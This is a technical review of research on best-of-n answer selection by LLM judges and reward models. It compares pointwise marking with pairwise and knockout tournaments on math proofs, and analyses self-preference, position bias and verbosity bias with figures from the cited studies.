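In 2025, three research teams used mathematical proofs to test whether grading answers one at a time works better than comparing them in pairs, and they reached three different conclusions. Majority voting doesn't work for proofs, so the quality of the choice depends on how well the selector can evaluate them.

### Three tests on proofs

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected 5,062 proofs by language models and had 13 people with olympiad experience mark them as correct or incorrect. For one part of the collection, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and then chose among them in four ways:

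- It judged each proof correct or incorrect and returned any proof that passed.
- It marked each proof from 0 to 7 and returned the one with the highest mark.
- It ran a knockout between pairs.
- It compared every pair and returned the proof with the highest Bradley-Terry rating. Dekoninck and colleagues call this format Swiss, but every proof met every other.

People had marked all eight proofs for 60 of the problems. Without selection, o4-mini's proofs were correct 26% of the time. Selecting by marking each proof separately raised this to about 36%, a knockout tournament to about 44%, and comparing all pairs to 47%. Separate marking stopped helping after five candidates, while the knockout and all-pairs comparisons kept improving up to eight.

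Four months later, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all 464 from 0 to 7. The paper's recommended selector, ProofGrader, has o3 mark each proof five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme in the prompt, and takes the median. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 on the experts' marks, while always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62. Knockout and all-pairs tournaments, also judged by o3, chose worse proofs on average at every number of candidates.

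With plain pass/fail verdicts from o3, the chosen proofs averaged only 2.48. Ma and colleagues report that ProofGrader closes 78% of the gap between that score and perfect choice. This percentage differs from recovery because it is measured from a weak selector's score instead of a random pick's.

Mahdavi and colleagues then reran both methods on both sets of proofs. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, marked each proof 32 times, compared all pairs, and repeated everything with eight random seeds. Which method did better depended on the model and the set of proofs.

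### The marking scheme

A marking scheme lists how many points each part of a proof is worth. One problem in Ma and colleagues' collection asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Its scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two for each of the next three steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from existing solutions, and experts found about 85% of them reasonable.

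The marking schemes made o3 a much better marker. On a separate set of 435 proofs, its marks were off by an average of 1.68 points without help and 0.96 points with the scheme and a reference solution. Without help, o3 marked poor proofs about 1.7 points too high and good proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with help. These errors bring the marks of good and poor proofs closer together, which makes it harder to choose between them.

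Ma and colleagues credit ProofGrader's win to this richer information, which suggests that the judge comparing pairs in their tournaments had less of it. The experts who scored the proofs had also used the marking schemes, and o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues gave it a different scheme from the experts'. Someone with a new problem to solve has neither a reference solution nor the examiners' scheme.

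But the rerun casts doubt on this explanation. When Mahdavi and colleagues added a reference proof and a marking scheme to the prompts, neither method chose better proofs, and Qwen3 chose worse ones. These additions may have helped o3 with five marks per proof and not other models with 32, but no experiment has tested that directly.

### The number of marks

The number of marks per proof fits the results better. In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, o4-mini marked each proof once, using eight calls. The knockout tournament used seven calls and returned a correct proof about eight percentage points more often. With 32 marks per proof, marking did as well as comparing all pairs.

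Mahdavi and colleagues read the judgements and found that repetition helps because the model often finds the mistake in at least one of them. Suppose a judge always passes a correct proof and spots the error in a faulty one 20% of the time. After one verdict each, the two proofs are tied 80% of the time. With 32 independent verdicts, the faulty proof passes all 32 only 0.08% of the time. Adding different judges helped less, and averaging the marks of several models rarely beat the best single model.

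*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports a similar effect when GPT-OSS-120B has to accept or reject single proofs. The test allowed it to reject at most 5% of valid proofs and measured the share of invalid ones it caught. On a set of 108 proofs of problems from the Putnam, a university competition, the only way to meet that limit with one verdict per proof was to accept every proof, which caught no invalid ones. Voting over 16 verdicts caught 38.4% of the invalid proofs. A more elaborate method called OSVerify, which divides the checking between a proposer and a validator, caught 70.4%, so repeating a simple prompt is not the best use of extra computation.

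Repeated marking is expensive when there are few candidates. For eight proofs, 32 marks each take 256 calls and comparing all pairs takes 28. But the cost of marking grows in proportion to n, while the number of pairs grows with its square. The two are equal when

32n = n(n − 1)/2, or n = 65

Marking each proof five times, as in ProofGrader, takes as many calls as comparing every pair once when there are 11 candidates. Each comparison includes two proofs, so marking starts to use fewer tokens than comparing at somewhat fewer than 11 candidates.

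### Small samples and different goals

Ma and colleagues used 29 problems, so each is worth 3.4 percentage points when the aim is to find a correct proof. Only 14 of the problems had a correct proof among the sixteen sampled, so the other 15 cannot distinguish between selectors on that measure. Running eight seeds averages out the judge's randomness but does not make up for having few problems. Toshniwal and colleagues pooled two years of problems from two competitions to test GenSelect because a single AIME has only 30 questions.

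Somewhat more evidence supports Dekoninck and colleagues' result. The 11-point gap between marking proofs separately and comparing all pairs is six or seven problems out of 60. All the selectors chose from the same proofs, so the difference between them is more reliable than their individual scores. Ranking also did best on a larger set of 134 problems, where it raised accuracy by 17 points. That set leaves out 18 problems on which a bug had made the tournament return the wrong proof.

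The people who marked the proofs also made mistakes. Two graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both of them marked. Mahdavi and colleagues treat this figure as the graders' accuracy, but if two graders err independently, it implies that each is wrong only about 5% of the time:

0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.904

The studies also defined success differently. Dekoninck and colleagues counted correct proofs, while Ma and colleagues averaged marks out of 7. On the 15 problems without a correct proof, a selector could still gain marks by finding the least bad attempt. Marks from 0 to 7 have their main advantage over pass/fail verdicts on these problems, but a user who needs a valid proof gains little from an attempt worth three points instead of one.

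### A knockout followed by repeated marking

With hundreds of candidates, comparing all pairs or marking every proof many times takes too much compute. A knockout takes much less, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best proof. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore combined a knockout with repeated marking. The generator writes 256 proofs and a knockout reduces them to 16. The judge then marks each survivor 32 times, and the proof with the highest average mark wins.

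The knockout stage takes 240 calls and marking the survivors another 512, for a total of 752.

| Method for 256 proofs | Selector calls |
|---|---|
| Full knockout | 255 |
| Knockout to 16, then 32 marks each | 752 |
| 32 marks for every proof | 8,192 |
| All pairs | 32,640 |

The combination also needs fewer sequential steps, because its knockout stage has four rounds instead of eight and all 512 marks can then run in parallel.

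The first stage, a knockout, reduces the number of proofs and raises the share that are right. If 10% of 256 proofs are right and the judge picks a right proof over a wrong one 80% of the time, the knockout formula gives a share of about 47% after four rounds. Repeated marking is then needed only for the remaining 16 proofs, of which seven or eight are right on average.

Mahdavi and colleagues tested the method mainly on problems with numerical answers, because those need no human graders. With GPT-OSS-120B, the method solved every AIME 2025 problem in all eight runs, which leaves no room to tell good configurations apart. They also used 19 harder problems, chosen because the model answered them correctly at least once but less than 70% of the time. Across these tests, the method clearly beat majority voting and matched or beat GenSelect.

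Success with final answers may not carry over to proofs. When Dekoninck and colleagues required a correct proof as well as a correct answer, o3's score fell by almost 30%. The only test of the combined method on proofs used a single problem, which Mahdavi and colleagues chose because the model could barely solve it. The method returned a correct proof half the time, and a GenSelect baseline without the scaled-up search never did. The test doesn't separate the gain due to additional candidates from the gain due to marking.

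The researchers had hoped to test more proofs by having GPT-5 grade them, but GPT-5 passed 7 of 48 faulty proofs that GPT-OSS-120B had written for two harder olympiad problems. Giving GPT-5 a reference solution did not help.

One of the seven concerned the sum of the k-th powers of the binomial coefficients in row n of Pascal's triangle. The problem asks for which k this sum is divisible by n + 1 for every n. The proof gave the right answer, all even k, but it counted arrangements around a circle and treated their number as equal to the sum. That number was actually n + 1 times the sum, so its divisibility by n + 1 proved nothing about the sum. GPT-5 described the counting as clear.

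An error rate of 7 in 48 matters most when correct proofs are rare. If 2 of 100 proofs were correct and GPT-5 passed both, it would also pass about 14 wrong ones. This problem remains even when the judge is much stronger than the model that wrote the proofs, as GPT-5 was here.

Later systems combine selection with other techniques. MiniMax's *MaxProof* adds a trained verifier and a stage that improves the proofs. Using it, the company's M3 model passed the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA olympiad. Such results show that the whole system works, but they do not isolate the selector's effect.

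### Judging one's own answers

In the experiments by Dekoninck and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues, each model chose among its own proofs. The developer then needs only one model, but a model may judge its own proofs least accurately. The table shows the percentage of proofs in the Open Proof Corpus that each of four models judged correctly.

| Proofs written by | Judge: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge: o4-mini | Judge: o3 | Judge: Qwen3-235B |
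|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
| o4-mini | 87.1 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| o3 | 91.6 | 83.1 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.6 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 84.4 |

All the models except Qwen3 were least accurate on their own proofs. Each figure has a margin of error of about three to five points, so the difference between Gemini's 79.4% on its own proofs and 80.6% on Qwen3's is within that margin. The drop for o3 is harder to dismiss as noise, because it was 7.9 to 10.9 points less accurate on its own proofs than on the other models'.

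Ma and colleagues found the same pattern in proofs marked out of 7. Their three judges, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each made their largest errors on their own proofs. On average, Gemini marked its own proofs 1.42 points too high and DeepSeek-R1 marked its own 0.99 too high, but o3 marked its own 0.37 too low.

When all the candidates come from one model, a judge that overrates them equally still ranks them the same way. If Gemini added 1.42 points to each of its own proofs, their order would not change. Selection suffers when the judge misses errors in some candidates but not in others. A model that relied on a false step when writing a proof will probably accept that step when judging it. When the candidates come from several models, overrating matters too, because a judge that favors its own work could pick it over better work by others.

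### Judges against reward models

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark covering mathematics, programming and instruction following. Up to eight models wrote ten answers to each question, one at temperature zero and nine at temperature 1.0. Ten models trained as judges, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and three reward models then chose among the answers.

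The benchmark's score is similar to recovery but has a different zero point:

score = (quality of chosen answer − quality of temperature-zero answer) ÷ (quality of best answer − quality of temperature-zero answer)

A score below zero means that a selector does worse than generating a single answer at temperature zero. Random choice scored −0.193, because sampling at temperature 1.0 makes the typical answer worse. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.177, and the best reward model scored 0.113. Measured from random choice instead, the judge achieved roughly 31% of the possible gain and the reward model roughly 26%.

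Only two of the ten judges beat the best reward model. Both had 70 billion parameters and compared all 45 pairs of the ten answers, while the reward models had at most 27 billion parameters and scored each answer once. Given the difference in compute, the reward model would have been the better choice for most users on this test. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, before judges commonly reasoned at length, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

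Nine of the ten judges could compare answers in pairs, six could mark them from 1 to 5, and five could do both. Comparing worked better than marking on seven of the eight datasets. Marking failed mainly because the judges were too lenient and gave many answers a 4 or a 5. The most lenient judges gave all ten answers the same high mark. The final choice then depended on how the system broke ties, and the result could range from very poor to nearly perfect.

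Judges helped most with following instructions and somewhat less with mathematics. In programming, they usually made results worse than the temperature-zero answer. In mathematics, no judge reliably beat a majority vote, and judges about a tenth the size of the generator made results worse on average.

Zhou and colleagues also show that a popular benchmark can hide such differences. The 8-billion-parameter version of the best judge is only four points behind the large version on RewardBench, but on JETTS it scored 0.039 to the large version's 0.177. RewardBench tests judges on pairs of answers from different models, so a judge can succeed by recognising a style, whereas all the answers to a JETTS question come from the same model.

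### One judge, three formats

Comparisons between methods are cleaner when the judge stays the same. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge, a judge that runs code, to score single answers, compare pairs and pick from a list. The table shows how often, in percent, the 8-billion-parameter version trained without examples from a stronger model identified the better answer on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Marking separately | Comparing the pair |
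|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 66.8 | 68.9 |
| CodeJudgeBench (programming) | 60.8 | 69.3 |
| RewardBench | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| RM-Bench | 76.3 | 83.7 |
| JudgeBench | 67.5 | 72.0 |

Comparing answers directly beat marking them separately every time, by 2.1 to 8.5 points. Ties between marks may account for part of the gap, as they did in Landesberg's matched pairs. The advantage isn't universal, because a judge has to be able to use the second answer. On PPE Correctness, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 61.9% to 74.8% when it compared answers directly, while a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters stayed at about 60% either way.

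Xu and colleagues tested picking from a list on only one benchmark, RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one good answer and several worse ones. TIR-Judge scored 73.4%, close to the 76.5% scored by Claude Opus 4, a far larger model. It did better than Claude in mathematics (84.1% to 74.9%) but much worse on questions of fact (64.8% to 82.7%). The test didn't include the other two formats, so it doesn't show whether picking from a list works better than comparing pairs.

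The ability to run code may matter more than the format. In one example, a user asks for a letter in all capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. An ordinary Qwen3 judge saw the two answers side by side, but it tried to count by reading, got 23 and 20, and chose the second. TIR-Judge wrote a short program that counted 58 and 60 and found that the second answer was not all in capitals, so it chose the first.

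Giving an untrained model the same tool barely helped and sometimes lowered accuracy. After training, TIR-Judge beat RRM, a judge that reasons only in text, by 3.9 to 6.7 points in best-of-n tests on AIME problems and a programming benchmark.

### The studies side by side

The table's last column gives the number of selector calls per question, in the same order as the selectors. These counts exclude generating the candidates. A dash means the figure is not available.

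| Study | Task | n | Selectors compared | Winner | Margin | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 60 proof problems | 8 | One mark each; knockout; all pairs | All pairs | About 11 points over marks, 3 over knockout | 8; 7; 28 |
| Ma and colleagues | 29 proof problems | 16 | Five marks each with marking scheme; knockout; all pairs | Marks | Ahead at every n | 80; 15; 120 |
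| Mahdavi and colleagues | The same 60 problems | 8 | 32 marks each; all pairs | Neither | Varies with the model | 256; 28 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | The same 29 problems | 16 | 32 marks each; all pairs | Neither | Varies with the model | 512; 120 |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | One proof problem | 256 | Knockout, then marks; GenSelect baseline | Knockout, then marks | 50% against 0% | 752; – |
| Zhou and colleagues (JETTS) | Mathematics, programming, instructions | 10 | One mark each; all pairs | All pairs | Ahead on 7 of 8 datasets | 10; 45 |
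| Xu and colleagues | Six judging benchmarks | 2 | One mark each; direct comparison | Direct comparison | 2.1 to 8.5 points | 2; 1 |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | 256 competition problems | 64 | Separate verdicts; GenSelect in groups of 16 | GenSelect | 3.0 points | 64 or more; 5 |
| Guan and Du | 150 AIME problems | 8 | Five criteria, judged separately; five criteria in a knockout | Knockout | 4.7 points | 40; 70 |
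| Landesberg | 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers | 2 | One mark each; direct comparison | Direct comparison | 40 points of recovery | 2; 1 |

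## How much does the order of the answers matter?

When a judge compares two answers, their order can affect which one it picks. Two 2023 papers, one by Peiyi Wang and colleagues and the other by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, reported this position bias in LLM judges. The usual check is the swap test, which shows the judge the same pair in both orders.

### Bias or inconsistency?

A judge may change its verdict by chance when the two answers are swapped, even if it has no position bias. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict on half of all pairs, but it would pick the first slot both times about as often as it picked the second slot both times. Position bias makes these two counts unequal. Asking several times in the same order shows how often the verdict changes by chance, and setting the temperature to zero removes most of that randomness.

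Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why a single order cannot reveal the bias. Let θ be the strength of the judge's preference for answer X over answer Y, based on their content, and β the strength of its preference for the first slot. The log-odds that it picks X over Y are then

X shown first: 2θ + 2β

Y shown first: 2θ − 2β

With only one order, a strong preference for X looks the same as a strong preference for the first slot. With both orders, the sum of the two lines divided by four is θ, and their difference divided by four is β. Most judges return a verdict rather than log-odds, so in practice β has to be estimated from many swapped pairs.

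### Three judges compared

Zhang and colleagues showed three judges 1,000 pairs of news summaries in both orders. The judges ran at temperature zero and answered with one letter (for the first summary, the second or a tie), without written reasoning. Each figure in the table is a number of pairs out of 1,000.

| Judge | Verdict changed | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Tie in one order only |
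|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in 79% of pairs, and its verdict stayed the same when the order was swapped in only 92 pairs. Used this way, it would be little better than a random selector. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary less often, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly favored it at all. The estimates of β were −2.35 for Claude Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek, which is compatible with zero. Leaving out ties, these values mean that the judges pick the second of two summaries they consider equally good 99%, 76% and 55% of the time, respectively.

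Asking for a single letter may have made the order bias worse, but written reasoning doesn't necessarily remove it. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers, swapping the order changed its preference by an average of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not it wrote an explanation. When it did write one, nearly all of that average came from a small share of pairs where its preference reversed completely.

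Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None scored above 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always favouring the same slot. But this test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Judges can easily see that two identical texts are equally good, but real pairs are harder to judge. Soumik also showed 400 pairs of chatbot answers to Claude Sonnet 4 in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts disagreed. 32.8% of the pairs ended in a tie, including some that the model had called a tie both times.

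### Why close candidates suffer most

In the formula, position adds the same amount to the log-odds of every pair, so it matters most when the judge has only a weak preference on content. The table uses GPT-4o-mini's β of −0.57 to show the percentage of the time that the judge picks the better answer, for pairs with different gaps in quality. It leaves out ties and assumes that the judge's preference on content is correct.

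| Without position bias | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| 80 | 56 | 93 | 74 |
| 95 | 86 | 98 | 92 |
| 99 | 97 | 99.7 | 98 |

The order of two answers hardly matters when one is much better than the other, but when they are close in quality, the judge usually picks the worse answer if the better one comes first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues, which found that the quality gap between two answers strongly affects position bias, while a difference in length does not.

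In best-of-n, the candidates usually come from one generator, so they tend to be closer in quality and style than answers from different models. Position bias could therefore be stronger than in the *BayesJudge* test, where the summaries came from sixteen systems. Mathematics is a partial exception, because two similar-looking solutions can differ decisively if one contains an error. But if the judge misses the error, the solutions will look equally good to it, and its choice may depend on their order.

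### Lists and marking schemes

Position bias also affects longer lists. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers in one prompt, either directly or after writing a verdict on every pair. They told it to avoid position bias, but it still tended to favour answers near the start. On a dataset with seven answers per question, the correlation between an answer's position and GPT-4o's judgement was 0.118 for direct ranking, 0.092 for ranking after pairwise verdicts and 0.086 for the pairwise verdicts themselves.

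Direct ranking was the most biased method but also the most accurate. It agreed with the reference labels on 86.1% of pairs, compared with 82.2% for ranking after pairwise verdicts and 80.4% for the pairwise verdicts alone. Those labels came from GPT-4o itself, but the same pattern held on two other datasets with independent labels, so the least biased method is not always the best one for selecting answers.

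Position bias can also affect a judge that sees one candidate at a time, because many prompts list what each mark from 1 to 5 means and the judge may favor a place in that list. Xu and colleagues rotated these descriptions so that each mark appeared equally often in each place. A judge without position bias would then choose each place 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last description 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B's choices were close to even.

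This bias can change which candidate comes top in best-of-n, even though every candidate is marked with the same list. Xu and colleagues had judges mark each of four candidates ten times with the descriptions in their usual order and ten times with them in different orders. The top candidate changed on 15–41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes probably just broke ties, because at temperature zero ten marks in the same order are nearly always the same whole number, while marks from ten different orders can average to a fraction.

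When a judge marked several criteria in one prompt, moving a criterion to a different place also changed its average mark by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Telling judges to ignore the order of the descriptions left the bias from that order almost unchanged, and asking for a step-by-step check reduced it by 8%. Showing two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

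### What a swap achieves

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask about each pair in both orders and toss a coin if the verdicts disagree. Suppose the judge is right with probability a₁ when the better candidate comes first and a₂ when it comes second. If the verdicts are independent, the final choice is right with probability

a₁a₂ + ½[a₁(1 − a₂) + a₂(1 − a₁)] = (a₁ + a₂)/2

Asking the judge once, in a random order, is as accurate as asking in both orders and tossing a coin between the two verdicts, and it takes half as many calls. This is true even if the verdicts are not independent, because tossing a coin between them amounts to using one of them at random.

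For example, if a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0.6, both verdicts are right 54% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree 42% of the time. The coin flip gives the right answer in half of the disagreements, so total accuracy is 54% + 21% = 75%, the average of 90% and 60%.

Swapping the order prevents any candidate from gaining a fixed advantage, but so does randomizing it. If a running-champion tournament always showed the champion first, a judge that always picks the second answer would return the last candidate to enter, however bad it was. Unlike randomizing, swapping also shows which pairs are undecided, because it calls the judge twice. In the example, the judge is right 93% of the time when its two verdicts agree, so a system can accept those verdicts and spend more computation on the other pairs.

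The best way to treat the undecided pairs depends on the task. Soumik recorded them as ties. This raised the five judges' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers where people's labels could also be ties. But it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where one answer is always better and a tie counts as wrong. Best-of-n has to return one candidate, so any tie must still be broken.

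A better prompt can reduce the number of undecided pairs. When Claude Sonnet 4 had to reason step by step and mark five criteria before giving its verdict, the share of ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%.

### What adds accuracy

If a judge's probabilities are available, a system can average them over the two orders before choosing. Suppose the judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first, and 40% when Y comes first. The two verdicts disagree, but the average is 65%, so X wins. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on RewardBench, with judges that explained their reasoning and could not declare a tie. The first column of figures counts a disagreement as half right, the average result of tossing a coin.

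| Judge | Combining verdicts (% right) | Averaging probabilities (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 59.6 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3 | 63.9 |

Averaging helped the small models considerably and GPT-4o hardly at all. When the judges could declare a tie, averaging raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% and GPT-4o's from 88.1% to 88.4%. It also made preferences more consistent. For Llama on MT-Bench, the share of three-answer groups without a consistent order fell from 23% to 4%. Under the definition used, ties can also make a group count as inconsistent, so part of this drop may come from having fewer ties.

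If the judge returns only text, the system can ask for a third verdict on the undecided pairs. In the earlier example, a third verdict in a random order is right 75% of the time, so total accuracy becomes

54% + 42% × 75% = 85.5%

This takes 2.42 calls per pair on average. A majority of three verdicts, each with the answers in random order, would be right 84.4% of the time and take three calls. Both figures assume independent errors, which is optimistic because judges tend to repeat their errors and the undecided pairs are likely to be the hardest.

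In an all-pairs tournament, the system can leave a pair undecided and give each candidate half a point. A candidate that beats four of its seven opponents in both orders, and wins in only one order against the other three, scores 5.5 points. Tossing a coin for each of those three pairs would give the same score on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.87 points, which could easily reverse the order of two close candidates. Half points avoid that noise, and results against other opponents help to separate the candidates in an undecided pair. Judging eight candidates this way takes 56 calls. With 28 calls, the system can compare each pair once and have every candidate appear first in three or four of its seven matches, which removes most of the fixed advantage from position.

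For a judge that picks from a list, the equivalent is to repeat the prompt with the candidates reshuffled each time, as one version of GenSelect does. Suppose a judge recognises the best of eight candidates 40% of the time and otherwise picks whichever comes first. If the order stays the same and the best candidate isn't first, the first candidate gets 60% of the votes, and more repeats only make its win more certain. If the order changes every time, the best candidate gets 47.5% of the votes and each of the others 7.5%, so the best candidate will usually win after even a modest number of repeats. With a single shuffled prompt, the judge would pick it only 47.5% of the time.

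Xu and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the order of the descriptions in marking schemes. Averaging the judges' marks over ten different orders brought them closer to human marks than using a single mark in the usual order. Averaging ten marks in the usual order gave only 8% of that improvement, while averaging over three different orders gave 70% and over five gave 87%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones.

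### Training on both orders

Developers can also train a judge on each pair in both orders, so that the order gives no clue to which answer people preferred. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* by swapping the order on each pass through the training data. The "position" in the title refers to the places of tokens in the judge's written assessment, not to the order of the answers.

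The method uses the short reasons that human labellers gave for their preferences:

1. The judge writes an assessment of two answers.
2. A slowly updated copy of the judge also reads the labeller's reason, and computes its own probabilities for each token of the assessment.
3. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's, but skips the 70% of tokens where the reason made the copy most certain relative to the judge.

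In one example, the judge was about to name completeness as a criterion, although the task asked for only one or two sentences. The labeller's reason mentioned that limit, and the copy spread its probability over alternatives such as precision and focus. Hong and colleagues keep tokens like these because they think the judge learns what matters from the alternatives, and that it would only memorise a particular word from tokens where the copy is nearly certain.

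They tested the judges as selectors on creative writing. GLM-4.5-Air wrote eight answers to each prompt, a 30-billion-parameter judge chose one in a knockout, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winner with a reference answer. Answers chosen by the new judge won 63.2% of these comparisons, compared with 61.2% when training used every token and 55.6% for a judge trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts. The test did not include a random choice among the eight answers, so it doesn't show how much of the possible gain any judge achieved.

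The new judge averaged 82.5% on two benchmarks of paired answers, compared with 80.3% for the judge trained by reinforcement learning. On the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, the reinforcement learning judge did better, scoring 87.4% to the new judge's 84.2%. All three judges trained on both orders, and Hong and colleagues did not measure position bias, so their results don't show how much swapping the order helped.

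## Do selectors favour longer answers?

A selector has verbosity bias if it favours longer answers by more than their content merits. This is hard to measure because longer answers are often better. They may cover more of the question or deal with a special case that a short answer leaves out. A judge that picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time may be biased, or the longer answer may be better that often.

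Lin (2026) argues in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* that longer answers got higher marks because they covered more of the marking scheme, and that a wordier style did not raise marks. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended exam questions and then marked all the answers, in most cases with an official answer or marking scheme. Among answers to the same question, length and marks had a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. Yet Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT's and scored almost the same, averaging 87.5% of full marks against 86.8%. This comparison does not rule out a bias towards length, which could have hidden the difference if GPT's answers were really better.

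Long responses were less often correct in the data behind *Unlocking the Critic* (2026). *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier work in which verbose answers were often less accurate and tended to come from uncertain models.

### Separating length from content

One test pads an answer without adding content and asks a judge to compare the two versions. An unbiased judge should call a tie. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version by Zheng and colleagues, who padded lists by repeating items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%. Neutral padding is hard to write because filler can make an answer worse, and a judge would then be right to prefer the shorter version.

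A truncation test cuts a complete answer short and checks whether the judge prefers the original, as it should. A judge that always picks the longer text gets a perfect score, so this test alone can't detect verbosity bias. It can detect the opposite bias, a preference for short answers even when they are incomplete.

Saito and colleagues avoided artificial answers and used pairs that people had already compared. They defined the bias as a difference between two error rates:

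bias = P(judge disagrees | people preferred the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees | people preferred the longer answer)

If a judge disagrees with people on 50% of pairs where people preferred the shorter answer and 17% of pairs where they preferred the longer one, its bias toward longer answers is the difference, 0.33. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.328 and GPT-3.5 had a bias of 0.428.

The measure counts people's preferences as correct, so it misses any bias that people share. It also ignores how much longer one answer is than the other. People in this dataset tended to prefer the longer answer, so a judge that cannot tell which answer is better will agree with them most often by always choosing the longer one, but doing so gives it the maximum bias of 1.

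### Judges that differ on padding

Soumik tested both padding and truncation in the study that found almost no position bias. The padding test used 50 pairs, with short answers averaging 64 words and long ones 178. Its score is the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where it preferred the shorter one. The truncation test used 25 pairs, each with a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length. The table gives the padding scores for three prompts and, for the plain prompt, the percentage of truncation pairs in which the judge chose the complete answer.

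| Judge | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, step-by-step reasoning | Padding, reasoning with five criteria | Chose complete answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100 |

With the plain prompt, three judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. All five could recognise a complete answer, so Claude's preference was not a general bias against length.

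The samples are small, and with 50 pairs the margin of error can be as large as 0.28. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. Only the results for Llama and Gemini Pro are clearly different from zero. The padding also failed in 16 pairs, where the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, counting the original as the longer answer. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

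More elaborate prompts usually increased the preference for length. The prompt with five criteria, which had improved Claude's agreement with people, also changed Claude's slight preference for short answers into a slight preference for long ones. Two of the criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, tend to favour longer answers, and none favours shorter ones. But the criteria can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's preference shifted almost as much when it only had to reason step by step.

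### Reward models that penalise length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can grow longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one of similar length (171 and 184 words on average), then had a language model lengthen the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model with no length bias would score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was the short version or the long one.

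The table shows how often each model did so, in percent, before and after a correction that Fein and colleagues devised.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
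| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

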